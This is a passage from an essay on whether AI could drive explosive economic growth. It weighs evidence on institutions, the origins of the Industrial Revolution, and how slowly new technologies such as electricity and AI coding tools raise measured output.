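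They also question the statistics that link schooling to income. Across countries, an extra year of average schooling goes with 25–35% higher income per person, whereas a worker who studies for an extra year typically earns only 6–10% more. A country could gain more than the student does if educated people made their neighbours more productive, but most studies find that such spillovers are small. To isolate the effect of schooling, they compared countries where early Protestant missionaries, who built schools so that people could read the Bible, had been more or less active. Once they also accounted for institutions, the estimated effect of an extra year often fell to 6–10%, while that of institutions remained large. However, their measure of institutions still relies partly on settler mortality, so Albouy's objections apply here too.

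Migrants' wages provide evidence that doesn't depend on colonial records. A nurse who moves to the United States has the same skills before and after the move. Her pay would barely change if poor countries were poor only because their workers lacked skills, and it would rise by the whole gap in output per worker if skills made no difference. Hendricks and Schoellman (2018), in *Human Capital and Development Accounting*, found that migrants from poor and middle-income countries earn two to three times as much after moving, and concluded that the country where people work explains about 40% of income differences and skills about 60%.

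For example, suppose an American worker produces 16 times as much as a worker in the migrant's home country, and the migrant's wage triples. On a log scale, the threefold gain covers about 40% of the gap. The remaining factor of 16/3, or about 5.3, is the other 60%. By the same measure, education accounts for only about a third of the gap in Hall and Jones's figures for Niger. Hall and Jones counted years of schooling, while the migrant comparison also captures what people learned in those years and at work.

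The 40% includes machines, roads and everything else that makes a place productive, so it doesn't measure the contribution of institutions alone. Institutions could also account for part of the 60%, since they may explain why one country has good schools and another does not. Hendricks and Schoellman put the share due to skills at between one-half and two-thirds, after allowing for the fact that workers with different levels of education cannot fully replace each other.

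This division matters for growth forecasts because AI could make skills cheap everywhere without changing the countries where they are used. A machine with the skills of an American engineer would produce less in a country with unreliable power and insecure contracts than in the United States, just as the engineer would.

### Does growth come before better institutions?

Glaeser and colleagues also argue that many countries escaped poverty through good policies, often under dictators, and improved their political institutions only afterwards. South Korea fits this description well.

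In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) studied 175 countries between 1960 and 2010, including 122 transitions to democracy and 71 away from it. They found that income tends to fall just before a country becomes democratic. A study that overlooks this slump could mistake the recovery for an effect of democracy, or miss a real effect because the new democracy starts from a low point. After correcting for the slump, they estimate that income per person is about 20% higher 25 years after a transition to democracy than it would otherwise have been. Two other methods, one of which used waves of democratisation that spread across a region, gave similar results. The level of income did not affect how likely a country was to become democratic.

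This result is evidence against the view that political institutions merely follow growth, but it is an average, so it does not contradict South Korea's history. A gain of 20% over 25 years adds only about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. It is also much smaller than the sevenfold gain that the settler study calculates for Nigeria, partly because democracy is only one of the institutions that might matter. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a democratic North Korea would not turn into South Korea, and might at first resemble a poor democracy with corrupt officials and a weak state.

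Protection from the government seems to matter more than efficient contract law. *Unbundling Institutions*, a 2005 paper by Acemoglu and Johnson, tried to separate their effects and found that contract law mainly affected the form of finance, such as whether firms borrow from banks or sell shares. Their explanation is that people can often redesign a deal to avoid a bad commercial court, but have few ways to protect themselves from a government that takes their property. Slow commercial courts may therefore threaten an acceleration in growth less than their delays suggest.

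### Income levels and growth rates

Countries' growth rates persist much less from decade to decade than characteristics such as education and political stability. *Good Policy or Good Luck?* (Easterly, Kremer and colleagues, 1993) found that the correlation from one decade to the next is 0.6 to 0.9 for these characteristics but only 0.1 to 0.3 for growth rates. Even at 0.3, one decade's growth accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the next. The paper therefore found little sign that well-governed countries grow quickly decade after decade, as they should if institutions determined growth rates. Luck explains much of why growth is less persistent, particularly changes in the prices of a country's exports and imports.

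They suggest that worldwide technology might determine long-run growth, while each country's characteristics determine how far it lags behind the leaders. Easterly (2003) adds some support in *National Policies and Economic Growth*, finding that the apparent effect of economic policies on income levels disappears once the comparison includes institutions.

Fast growth is also hard to predict from reforms. Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2005), in *Growth Accelerations*, identified more than 80 cases since the 1950s in which a country's growth rose by at least two percentage points and stayed high for eight years. Most did not follow a major economic reform or a change of political regime, and most reforms did not lead to an acceleration. But reform did make an acceleration more likely to last. Perhaps a poor country can start growing after removing one particular obstacle, and needs better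 institutions mainly to keep growing.

The distinction between raising the level of income and raising its growth rate depends on labour being scarce. If better courts raised productivity by 20% today, output would rise once and growth would then return to its old rate, so leaving them out would matter little to a long-run growth forecast. In an economy that grows just by building AI workers, the same courts would raise growth from 25% to 30% permanently, just as abolishing the licensing office's fees would double it. Economists could therefore be right that institutions mainly affect income levels now, and still underestimate how much they would affect growth after full automation.

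### China as an exception and a precedent

China's economy grew by about 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, according to official figures, which made it about 38 times as large. Throughout that time, the country was ruled by a single party that no court or election could remove. Under the theory of Acemoglu and colleagues, people should have been reluctant to invest, because such a powerful government could not credibly promise to leave their property alone.

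Defenders of the theory can point out that China's economic institutions improved a great deal. Farmers gained the right to sell part of their harvest for their own profit, and the government let private and foreign firms expand. Growth followed a change in incentives, as it did in South Korea under Park. China was also catching up with richer countries, and its growth had slowed below 7% by 2018.

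This answer explains why growth was possible, but not why people invested heavily for 40 years under a government they had to trust not to take everything back. Local officials who wanted growth in their own districts may have partly substituted for independent courts. Nunn and Valencia Caicedo (2024), in an article on the economics prize, say it is unclear whether good institutions look the same everywhere, and China is a strong reason for this doubt. Forecasters should therefore be careful about treating the absence of Western courts and parliaments as proof that a country cannot grow quickly.

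China shows that a country of a billion people can double its output every seven or eight years while still rewriting many of its economic rules. But explosive growth would be about three times as fast. China's leaders could also study foreign commercial laws and stock exchanges before setting up their own, whereas nobody has yet written the laws of an economy in which machines do most of the work.

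### From poor countries to the frontier

Nearly all of this evidence is about why some countries fail to use technology that others already have. North Korea could have built the same factories as South Korea, and a Nigerian firm can buy the same machines as a Chilean one. Explosive growth depends on how quickly the frontier economies can advance, which a comparison between Nigeria and Chile does not measure.

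The settler study rates countries on how safe property is from seizure. Countries like the United States already score near the top, so we cannot use the rating to learn what would make them grow faster. A country could score ten out of ten and still take a decade to approve a power line. The estimates are more useful for judging what a country could lose if its institutions got worse. If a frontier government began to seize data centres, the experience of poorer countries suggests that the losses could be large.

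Bad institutions in poor countries would also do little to prevent explosive growth of the world economy. Suppose countries that produce a quarter of GWP did not grow at all. For GWP to grow by 30% a year, the others would have to grow by 40% in the first year and slightly less each year after that, as their share of the total rose. The stagnant countries would not hold back the rest unless they controlled a mineral or another input that nobody could replace.

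Even at the frontier, institutions that worked well under old technology may not work well under new technology. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a society that protects only the property of a small elite. This may do little harm while the elite has all the important opportunities to invest, but it does great harm when growth depends on investment by other people. The Royal Swedish Academy notes that the reversal of fortune came mainly with industrialisation, and that in the middle of the eighteenth century India still had more industrial production than the future United States. Once there were factories to build, institutions that had been compatible with relative wealth for centuries became a serious handicap within a few generations.

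## What caused the Industrial Revolution, and why it matters for the forecast

Arguments for explosive growth often start from a historical feedback loop in which larger populations produced more ideas, and those ideas made it possible to feed more people. According to other accounts, the Industrial Revolution needed particular laws, habits of thought or social attitudes, and a larger workforce would have achieved little without them.

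### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, wrote the loop down as a model. Take the island before it had any machines, with P people farming a fixed area of land, T:

Y = A · P^(1−γ) · T^γ

As before, γ measures how strongly output depends on the input that cannot grow, which here is land. Kremer assumes that people multiply until income per person falls back to the level at which births only just replace deaths. Each person also has the same chance of a useful idea however many others there are, and everyone can use the idea, so technology improves faster when there are more people:

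(dA/dt)/A = b · P

The constant b is research productivity per person. Kremer's generous estimate of γ is a third, in which case a 10% improvement in technology lets the island feed 33% more people at the old standard of living. In general population grows 1/γ times as fast as technology, which gives

(dP/dt)/P = (b/γ) · P

A population twice as large therefore grows at twice the rate. If a population of 100 islanders starts growing at 0.3% a year, it reaches 200 after 167 years, 400 after another 83 and 800 after another 42. The equation gives an infinite population after 333 years. In Kremer's fuller model, the population never becomes infinite, because people cannot multiply fast enough to keep up with technology. Incomes then rise, and richer families have fewer children.

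Estimates of world population fit this surprisingly well. In 10,000 BCE, about 4 million people were alive, and the population was growing by 0.0045% a year. By 1960, there were 3 billion people, and the population was growing by 2% a year. Population had risen about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold.

Kremer accounts for institutions through their effect on b, and accepts that they may be the main reason one country invents more than another, or more in one century than in the next. The theory requires only that institutions do not vary systematically with population over the long run.

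### Five regions separated by the sea

Ideas spread between countries, so comparing China with Belgium cannot test the theory. Kremer instead used five regions that had no contact with each other after rising seas flooded the land bridges between them at the end of the last ice age. The larger regions presumably started with more people, so by 1500 they should have had better technology.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Technology around 1500 |
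|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | The most advanced of the five |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | Farming, cities and elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and polished stone tools |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | Hunting and gathering, without fire-making or bone tools |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | None, because the inhabitants had died out |

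If size made no difference, the five regions would have a 1 in 120 chance of falling into this order. That is suggestive, but five regions is a small sample, and Davidson notes that Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals for farming. The model predicts the order correctly but gets some of the amounts wrong. When Kremer fits it to the Old World, it predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' actual population density.

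The comparison also ends in 1500 and treats the whole Old World as one region, so it cannot explain why industry began in Britain rather than in China, which had about 160 million people in 1600, many times England's population. Kremer's theory explains roughly when growth should have taken off in the world as a whole, but not where it should have started.

### The nineteenth century was too fast

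In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a similar curve to GWP since 10,000 BCE. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power, which he estimates at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. He added random shocks to represent events like the Black Death and simulated thousands of alternative histories. Starting from 2019, half of the simulated paths reach infinite output by 2047.

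Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data up to 1700 and simulating growth to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated paths. The results for 1870 and 1913 were nearly as extreme, even though the model was by then fitted to data that included earlier years of industrial growth. Since 1990 the world has grown more slowly than in most of the simulated paths. Roodman concludes that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern.

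The good fit before 1800 adds less to Kremer's evidence than it might seem. Most people lived near subsistence until then, so estimates of early GWP are little more than population estimates multiplied by a constant income.

### Why Britain, and why then?

Kremer suggests that b may have risen around 1800, either for social and economic reasons or because a group of related inventions became possible at about the same time. Historians have tried to say what changed.

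Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, starts with the centuries when inventions did not lead to growth. Europeans had windmills, heavy ploughs and eventually printing presses, yet income per person in England and Sweden hardly rose between 1300 and 1700. According to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), Mokyr argues that people knew what worked but not why. They had recipes and drawings, which he calls prescriptive knowledge, but lacked propositional knowledge, an understanding of the regularities in nature that make a recipe work. They therefore could not tell which improvements were worth trying, and some tried to build perpetual motion machines.

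During the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, scientists began to insist on exact measurement and repeatable experiments, and their results reached workshops. Engineers used new discoveries about air pressure to improve the steam engine, and steelmakers learned how oxygen removes carbon from molten iron. This explains why growth took off after the Scientific Revolution and not before. To explain why it took off in Britain, Mokyr points to the country's many skilled artisans, who could turn a design into a product, and to Parliament, where groups that stood to lose from new technology had to bargain and could less easily block it.

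The science was shared across Europe, so Mokyr's explanation of why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain depends entirely on the artisans and Parliament. That explanation can be tested on only one case. Some of the most important early machines, such as those for spinning cotton, also needed very little science.

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, emphasise the Glorious Revolution of 1688, after which Parliament could restrain the crown and the government's promise to respect property became believable. Their evidence comes from capital markets, where people's willingness to lend showed that they trusted the promise. Of all the explanations, this one has the most exact date and place, which makes it the easiest to check.

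It is hard to see how the Glorious Revolution of 1688 could have started England's growth, which began almost a century earlier. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870, correcting for the plagues that pushed wages up by making workers scarce. They found that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by 2% a decade until 1800 and by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. Growth thus sped up more than a century after the revolution. Secure property may still have helped growth to last.

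The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey also doubts that 1688 was decisive, because English property had been fairly secure for centuries. In *Bourgeois Equality* (2016), McCloskey instead credits a change in attitudes to commerce. People began to respect merchants and inventors, first in Holland and then in Britain, and ambitious people who might once have sought a place at court went into business. This theory fits a start around 1600 better than the constitutional account does, and it covers the Dutch as well as the British. But respect is hard to measure, and merchants may have become respectable because they had become rich. The theory also does not by itself explain why the Dutch, who respected commerce earlier, did not industrialise first.

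Another result from Bouscasse and colleagues may matter more for AI than any of these. They find that much of the rise in output growth during the Industrial Revolution came from the falling importance of land in production, not from faster productivity growth. This corresponds to a fall in γ in Kremer's equation. If technology improves by 0.2% a year, population can grow by 0.6% a year when γ is a third, and by 2% when γ is a tenth. Growth can therefore speed up a great deal without faster invention if the economy comes to depend less on an input it cannot expand. AI that replaced workers would reduce the economy's dependence on labour in the same way.

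### A smooth acceleration or a single step?

If the loop between people and ideas drove long-run growth, the growth rate should have risen gradually for thousands of years. If something changed around the Industrial Revolution, the growth rate could have been low and roughly constant until then, and risen only once. Good data on ancient populations would help decide between these views.

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) found that such data hardly exist. Kremer's numbers for the years from 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from "a single speculative paragraph" in a much older book. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 population atlas was Kremer's main source, preferred their own estimate for the year 1 partly because it lay closer to a smoothly rising curve. An estimate chosen this way cannot be used to establish the curve's shape. Garfinkel also looked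 at archaeological data and concluded that a single transition fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

An error in a single population estimate can make an acceleration look like a slowdown, or the reverse. If 170 million people were alive in the year 1, population grew by 0.037% a year over the preceding ten thousand years and by 0.061% a year over the next fifteen hundred. If there were 255 million, the rates were 0.042% and 0.034%. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, agrees that an error of this size is easily possible. But he thinks that throwing out the bad data should leave us uncertain, not convinced that there was a step change in growth. The better data begin around 1500 and show growth rising over several centuries.

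In a separate reply, Roodman finds it quite plausible that growth has accelerated in episodes, and that all of them are behind us. But past episodes would not rule out another. The economist Robin Hanson described the past as a series of jumps between steady growth rates, and calculated from their sizes that after the next jump the economy might double within days or weeks. A handful of jumps is thin evidence for that estimate. Still, anyone who cites the episodic pattern as an argument against explosive growth has to explain why there should be no more episodes, and the declining role of land suggests an obvious candidate for the next one.

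### Tenfold increases or three percentage points?

We can infer that growth accelerated without relying on ancient data. According to the economist Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, average income in the United States is about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starvation. At 2% growth a year, income rises a hundredfold in about 230 years. If incomes had grown that fast for much longer, Americans' ancestors would have started out too poor to survive.

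Davidson argued that growth rose tenfold from 0.03% to 0.3%, and tenfold again to 3%, so another tenfold rise, to 30%, is conceivable. Benjamin Jones objects that these ratios depend almost entirely on the starting point. If growth in some ancient period was zero, it has since risen by an infinite ratio, and the same reasoning would make infinite growth plausible. History reliably shows only an increase of about three percentage points, and explosive growth would need another 27.

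Davidson concedes that the ratio is sensitive and so puts less weight on it, but asks us to imagine two economists in 1600. One says that growth has already risen tenfold, so it might do so again. The other replies that it has only ever risen by 0.3 percentage points, and that 3% growth would fit centuries of progress into a decade. The second economist sounds more sensible but turns out to be wrong.

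To prevent an arbitrarily low starting point, Davidson proposes counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of GWP. By this rule 0.3% barely counts, because GWP grew mainly through population until 1800, and in Kremer's figures the world's population doubled fewer than one and a half times between 1400 and 1800. If that rate is left out, growth made a single jump from about 0.04% to 3%, a factor of 75. Another jump of that size would take growth to 225% a year, which is the kind of conclusion Jones was warning about.

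Adding percentage points has no better justification, since no theory of growth implies that growth rates rise by equal amounts. The example of 1600 is a good answer to people who dismiss 30% growth because nobody has ever seen it, but it is not a reason to expect such growth. The two disagreed less by the end of their exchange. Benjamin Jones still found decades of 30% growth very hard to believe, but thought a limited period, such as ten years, was more plausible.

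### What the forecast loses if the history is wrong

Erdil and Besiroglu count their research-based growth model's ability to explain the acceleration before 1900 in its favour. They grant that institutional accounts should lower confidence, but add that they would still find the mechanism persuasive even if it described history poorly. Whether this is reasonable depends on which argument for explosive growth we are considering.

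Forecasts that extend the historical curve are weakened the most, because there is little reason to believe them if growth rose in a single step. Roodman's model gives 2043 as the median date for the first year of explosive growth. Davidson's version, which starts from today's slower growth, gives a median of 2082, with an 80% range from 2035 to 2870. When Davidson refitted Roodman's model to data from 1300 onwards, explosive growth by 2100 remained more likely than not, but this was no longer true with data from 1600 onwards. The forecasts therefore depend partly on old, unreliable data. Davidson does not rely on them, because they assume that more output still leads to more people.

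The equations for an economy of AI workers are much less affected, because neither λ/φ nor β comes from data on early history. They also imply slower acceleration than Roodman's curve, since a doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 18% instead of 46%.

These equations would lose their only test. Davidson acknowledges that modern economies lack increasing returns to accumulable inputs, and that this is a reason to doubt what the models predict for an economy that has them. The world before 1880 was supposed to be the example of such an economy. If institutions caused its growth, nobody has yet observed the mechanism meant to drive explosive growth. This seems a bigger loss than Erdil and Besiroglu allow, although it is a reason for uncertainty and not evidence that the mechanism would fail.

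The forecast also depends on how institutions affected growth. If Mokyr is right, b rose because scientists and craftsmen began to learn from each other. Frontier economies still have laboratories and engineers, so b should still be high, and a billion AI researchers could make good use of it. The Nobel Prize's account even suggests that AI could strengthen the link between scientific and practical knowledge. So someone can believe that institutions caused the Industrial Revolution and still expect explosive growth.

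The forecast is less secure if growth needs institutions to keep improving. Davidson cites an estimate by Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues that 20–40% of the growth in American output per person over about 60 years came from a better use of talent, for example as women and people of colour entered professions that had been largely closed to them. AI researchers could not repeat this gain by running more experiments. If the same share of productivity growth is subtracted before estimating the returns to research, λ/φ falls from 0.32 to between 0.19 and 0.26. At β = 0.95 growth still accelerates, but more slowly. Even with β = 1, output would have to rise between 220-fold and 920-fold for growth to go from 10% to 30%, compared with less than a hundredfold before the correction. This adjustment is rough and does not refute the mechanism, but it shows how growth's dependence on institutions could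 delay explosive growth beyond the point at which land or energy runs short.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's other route to explosive growth, the economy builds AI workers. This route depends on whether today's institutions let people save and invest, not on history such as the events of 1688 in England.

Disagreement about why Britain was first also matters for the forecast, because the right conditions for an AI-driven takeoff might be just as rare. Davidson argues that one country with the right conditions would be enough. Suppose a country that produces 5% of GWP starts growing by 40% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. At first GWP grows by less than 5% a year. After about 13 years the country produces nearly three-quarters of GWP, and world growth reaches 30%. By then its output has risen about 75-fold, so it would need enough land, energy and imported materials to keep expanding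 while the rest of the world fell behind.

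## Why new technology takes time to raise output

A country with all the right conditions for an AI-driven takeoff would still have to put the technology to use. The growth equations leave out this step, because in them a rise in A makes every firm more productive immediately. In practice, a firm has to buy the new technology, reorganise its work around it, train its staff, find suppliers who can support it and eventually scrap the equipment it replaces. If most firms need a few years to do this, explosive growth comes slightly late, but if they need forty, it might not happen at all.

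### How electricity reached the factory

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electricity did little for the productivity of American factories until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David examined this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were wondering why computers had not raised productivity either.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. Long shafts wasted power, so owners spread workshops over several floors to keep the shafts short. The whole shaft had to turn even when only one machine was needed.

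Buying an electric motor was easier than reorganising a factory to make good use of it. Many early buyers replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, so the work changed little. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own small motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, switch them off separately and put up lighter, single-storey buildings.

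At first, few architects and engineers knew how to design a factory around electric motors, and power became cheap enough only after utilities had built much larger networks. An owner whose old mill still worked also had a good reason to wait until it wore out. David reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and only slightly more than half by the early 1920s. TFP growth in manufacturing was about five percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the decade before, and the spread of electric motors statistically accounts for roughly half of that increase.

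Some of these steps are much slower than others. A firm can buy a motor in a week and train an electrician in a year or two, but it may not replace a brick mill for decades. AI software avoids this slowest step because firms can install it in the buildings they already have. A factory owner who wants to replace workers with robots faces much the same problem as the mill owner, unless the robots can use the equipment that people use now.

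In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after it was invented. Differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

The average lag of 45 years is a poor forecast for AI. It includes many poor countries that adopted late, whereas growth in gross world product depends mostly on large economies near the technological frontier. Comin and Hobijn also found that countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. But they measured the lag only until a technology first arrived in a country, which leaves out most of the time it took to spread from the first factory to the last.

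### Why the length of the transition decides the growth rate

If every firm waited 20 years to adopt AI and then all adopted it at the same time, explosive growth would come 20 years later but be just as fast. Growth would be slower if the gain came gradually. The table shows the yearly growth from a one-time rise in output spread over time, assuming that output rises by the same percentage each year and nothing else changes.

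| Total rise in output | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| Tenfold | 26% | 12% | 6% |
| Hundredfold | 58% | 26% | 12% |

A hundredfold gain in output has to be complete within about 17.5 years to keep growth above 30% a year. If it takes four decades, as factory electrification did, growth averages only 12% a year, which would be extraordinary but not explosive.

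Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up, then slows again as the last firms join, so growth is faster than average in the middle years. If the doublings of output follow this S-curve, a hundredfold gain could briefly produce explosive growth of 30% a year around its midpoint, even if the middle 80% of the doublings took 19 years.

A lag also reduces output more when technology improves quickly. If the best technology gets 1% better each year, a firm using five-year-old methods is about 5% behind. If it gets 10% better each year, the same firm is 38% behind. In an economy that grows by building AI workers, that lag would also slow the growth of the stock of machines by about 38%, for example from 30% a year to 19%.

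A fixed lag would also remove the growth equations' prediction that output becomes infinite at a finite date. If every discovery took five years to reach production, firms in any five-year period could use only the discoveries made before that period began. Output would therefore stay finite, although growth would keep speeding up.

### The early dip in measured productivity

Suppose ten of the island's 100 workers spend a year planning new workshops instead of making goods. Output falls from 100 tonnes to 93. A statistician who still counts 100 workers but cannot count their plans records a 7% fall in TFP. The new workshops then open and output rises to 120 tonnes. TFP seems to have jumped by 29%, but part of that is the return on the year of planning, which the statistician never counted as output.

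A technology with many uses requires firms to invest in new procedures, skills and ways of organising work. National accounts miss much of this investment, so they understate productivity growth early on and overstate it later. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When they corrected American figures for such investments tied to computer hardware and software, total factor productivity (TFP) at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level.

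Weak productivity figures are therefore poor evidence that AI will never raise output much. But people could use the J-curve to explain away any disappointing figure, so those who rely on it should be able to point to the training and reorganisation that firms are paying for. The measurement error is also fairly small, since 16% built up over decades is less than one year of explosive growth. An error of that size is unlikely to hide explosive growth once it has started, though it could hide the preparations for it.

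### Writing software faster and shipping it

Programmers adopted AI earlier and more heavily than most workers, and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it is accepted.

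The company did not reach its target until the tenth month. Developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. They had started using AI at different times, so He et al. could compare each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of colleagues in the same month. Output barely changed when the company issued the order. It rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and by April 2026 it was about 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at the same time, so He et al. could not determine how much of it was due to AI.

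Heavy users of AI roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, although more productive developers may simply have used AI more. AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. An old codebase seems a bit like an old mill, in that people can add a new tool but can't rearrange everything around it.

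Code review became the new problem because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The company gave much of the checking to AI. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. People also commented on fewer changes and approved more without any comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects and does not show how useful the extra code was.

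Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied how AI tools affected both coding and software releases, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers saved 180% more changes to their code and worked on 50% more projects, but released 30% more software.

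The authors attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks such as reviewing code and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows, even lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for tasks in general. They also checked four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared in most of them, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise. The extra apps may be bad, or users may need time to find them, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

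A third study, by Chen and Stratton (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. After a firm adopted AI agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code, but the number of tasks they completed and put into use did not rise significantly. The estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Reviews also took longer, and more changes needed revision.

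The limits these figures show may not be permanent. Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete raised releases by 10%, and that the later tools brought the total increase to 30%. For developers who used every tool, that is about 7% a year from 2022 to 2026, so even this reduced gain is fast by ordinary standards. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that the researchers expect better AI to ease the human bottlenecks.

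But these gains are in the industry where AI is most advanced. If output there rises much less than coding activity, forecasters cannot assume that AI will speed up the whole economy as much as it speeds up individual tasks.

### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Delays in research matter especially for forecasts of explosive growth, because these forecasts assume that research will keep growth accelerating. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 American and British scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They put most of that time back into research.

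If they work 40 hours a week, they can now do the same work in 33, so they get about 21% more done. With λ/φ at 0.32, a permanent rise of that size in all research would eventually make TFP about 6% higher. The gain is useful, but it is a level effect and would take years to arrive.

AI's effect on output also depends on whether the later stages of research keep up. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), an interview with Codreanu. Codreanu said that the tasks AI does less well still hold back discovery. Laboratory work seems to be one of them, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found a similar imbalance in the messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to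 ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's requests.

A backlog of untested ideas can mean that science has slowed down at the testing stage, or just that scientists have more ideas worth testing. With a longer list, they can pick better experiments, which would make each one more valuable even if they ran no more of them. The survey relies on scientists' own impressions and did not count discoveries, so we cannot use it to estimate the size of this benefit.

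Some experiments take a long time no matter how many researchers are available. Benjamin Jones gives the example of an AI system that can't decide between its theories until someone builds a larger particle collider. AI might find a cheaper test, but a study of a drug's effects over ten years takes ten years unless researchers find an earlier sign of the outcome.

### Does human and organisational change set the pace?

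Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit this transformation more than the speed of AI progress will. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), arguing that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

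Kapoor and colleagues sensibly look for ways to ease bottlenecks rather than treating them as fixed. If AI designs drugs quickly but clinical trials take years, for example, they ask whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. Their position therefore doesn't rule out fast growth, because the pace they describe could change if people reformed the slow parts.

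The evidence from software supports Kapoor and colleagues on what has to change. Months of practice and a new way of reviewing code achieved a lot, but an order from management achieved little. It is less clear that such change must be slow. The software company reorganised its reviews in less than a year, whereas factory owners took four decades to reorganise around electric motors. Ruling out explosive growth would require knowing how fast organisations can change when the reward is much larger than usual, and Kapoor and colleagues give no estimate of this.

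AI is likely to spread faster than electricity did, partly because people can use it on phones and computers they already own. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Personal computers had reached only about 20% after three years. In a survey cited by He and colleagues, more than 70% of developers were using AI every day by 2026.

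However, the number of users overstates how far a technology has changed production. A mill owner who had swapped the steam engine for one large motor counted as a user of electricity, and the light users at the software company counted as users of AI even though they gained nothing. Bick and colleagues estimated that AI assisted at most 3.5% of American working hours in 2024, though the figure is surely higher now.

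AI can also help with its own installation, which an electric motor could not. It can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, teach employees how to use it, and take over work that would otherwise pile up at later stages, as automated code review already does. If AI gets better at such work, adoption lags will shrink, and forecasts based on past lags will overestimate the delay.

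I would expect this to work best where the obstacle is a shortage of skilled labour.

AI helps less when a firm hesitates because nobody knows who would be responsible for a mistake. Chen and Stratton note that firms usually carry out security checks, get legal approval and run a small trial before they buy AI tools, and that some take much longer than others. AI could prepare the paperwork in minutes, but a manager still has to decide whether to trust it.

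New firms avoid many of these problems because they have no old routines to change. David found that factories in new and quickly growing industries were among the first to give each machine its own motor, and AI's larger effect in newer software projects fits this pattern. If firms built around AI started with 1% of the economy and doubled their output every year while all other firms' output stayed constant, the whole economy would be growing by 30% a year after about five and a half years. If the new firms' output grew by 50% a year instead, reaching that rate would take about 12 years.

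This calculation assumes that the new firms add to total output. A firm that takes customers from an older competitor raises GWP only to the extent that it produces more or better goods. New firms also need buyers, and in the app marketplaces developers launched more apps without attracting more use. Competition from new firms still makes a forty-year transition less likely in industries that are easy to enter, but hospitals, power grids and government offices are much harder to replace with a start-up.

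### Replacing the machines

Benjamin Jones doubts that physical equipment could change quickly enough for productivity to double every two and a half years. Growth that fast would almost certainly require new kinds of equipment again and again. When people moved from horses to aeroplanes, they had to build airports, set up supply chains and train pilots, and they had decades to do it.

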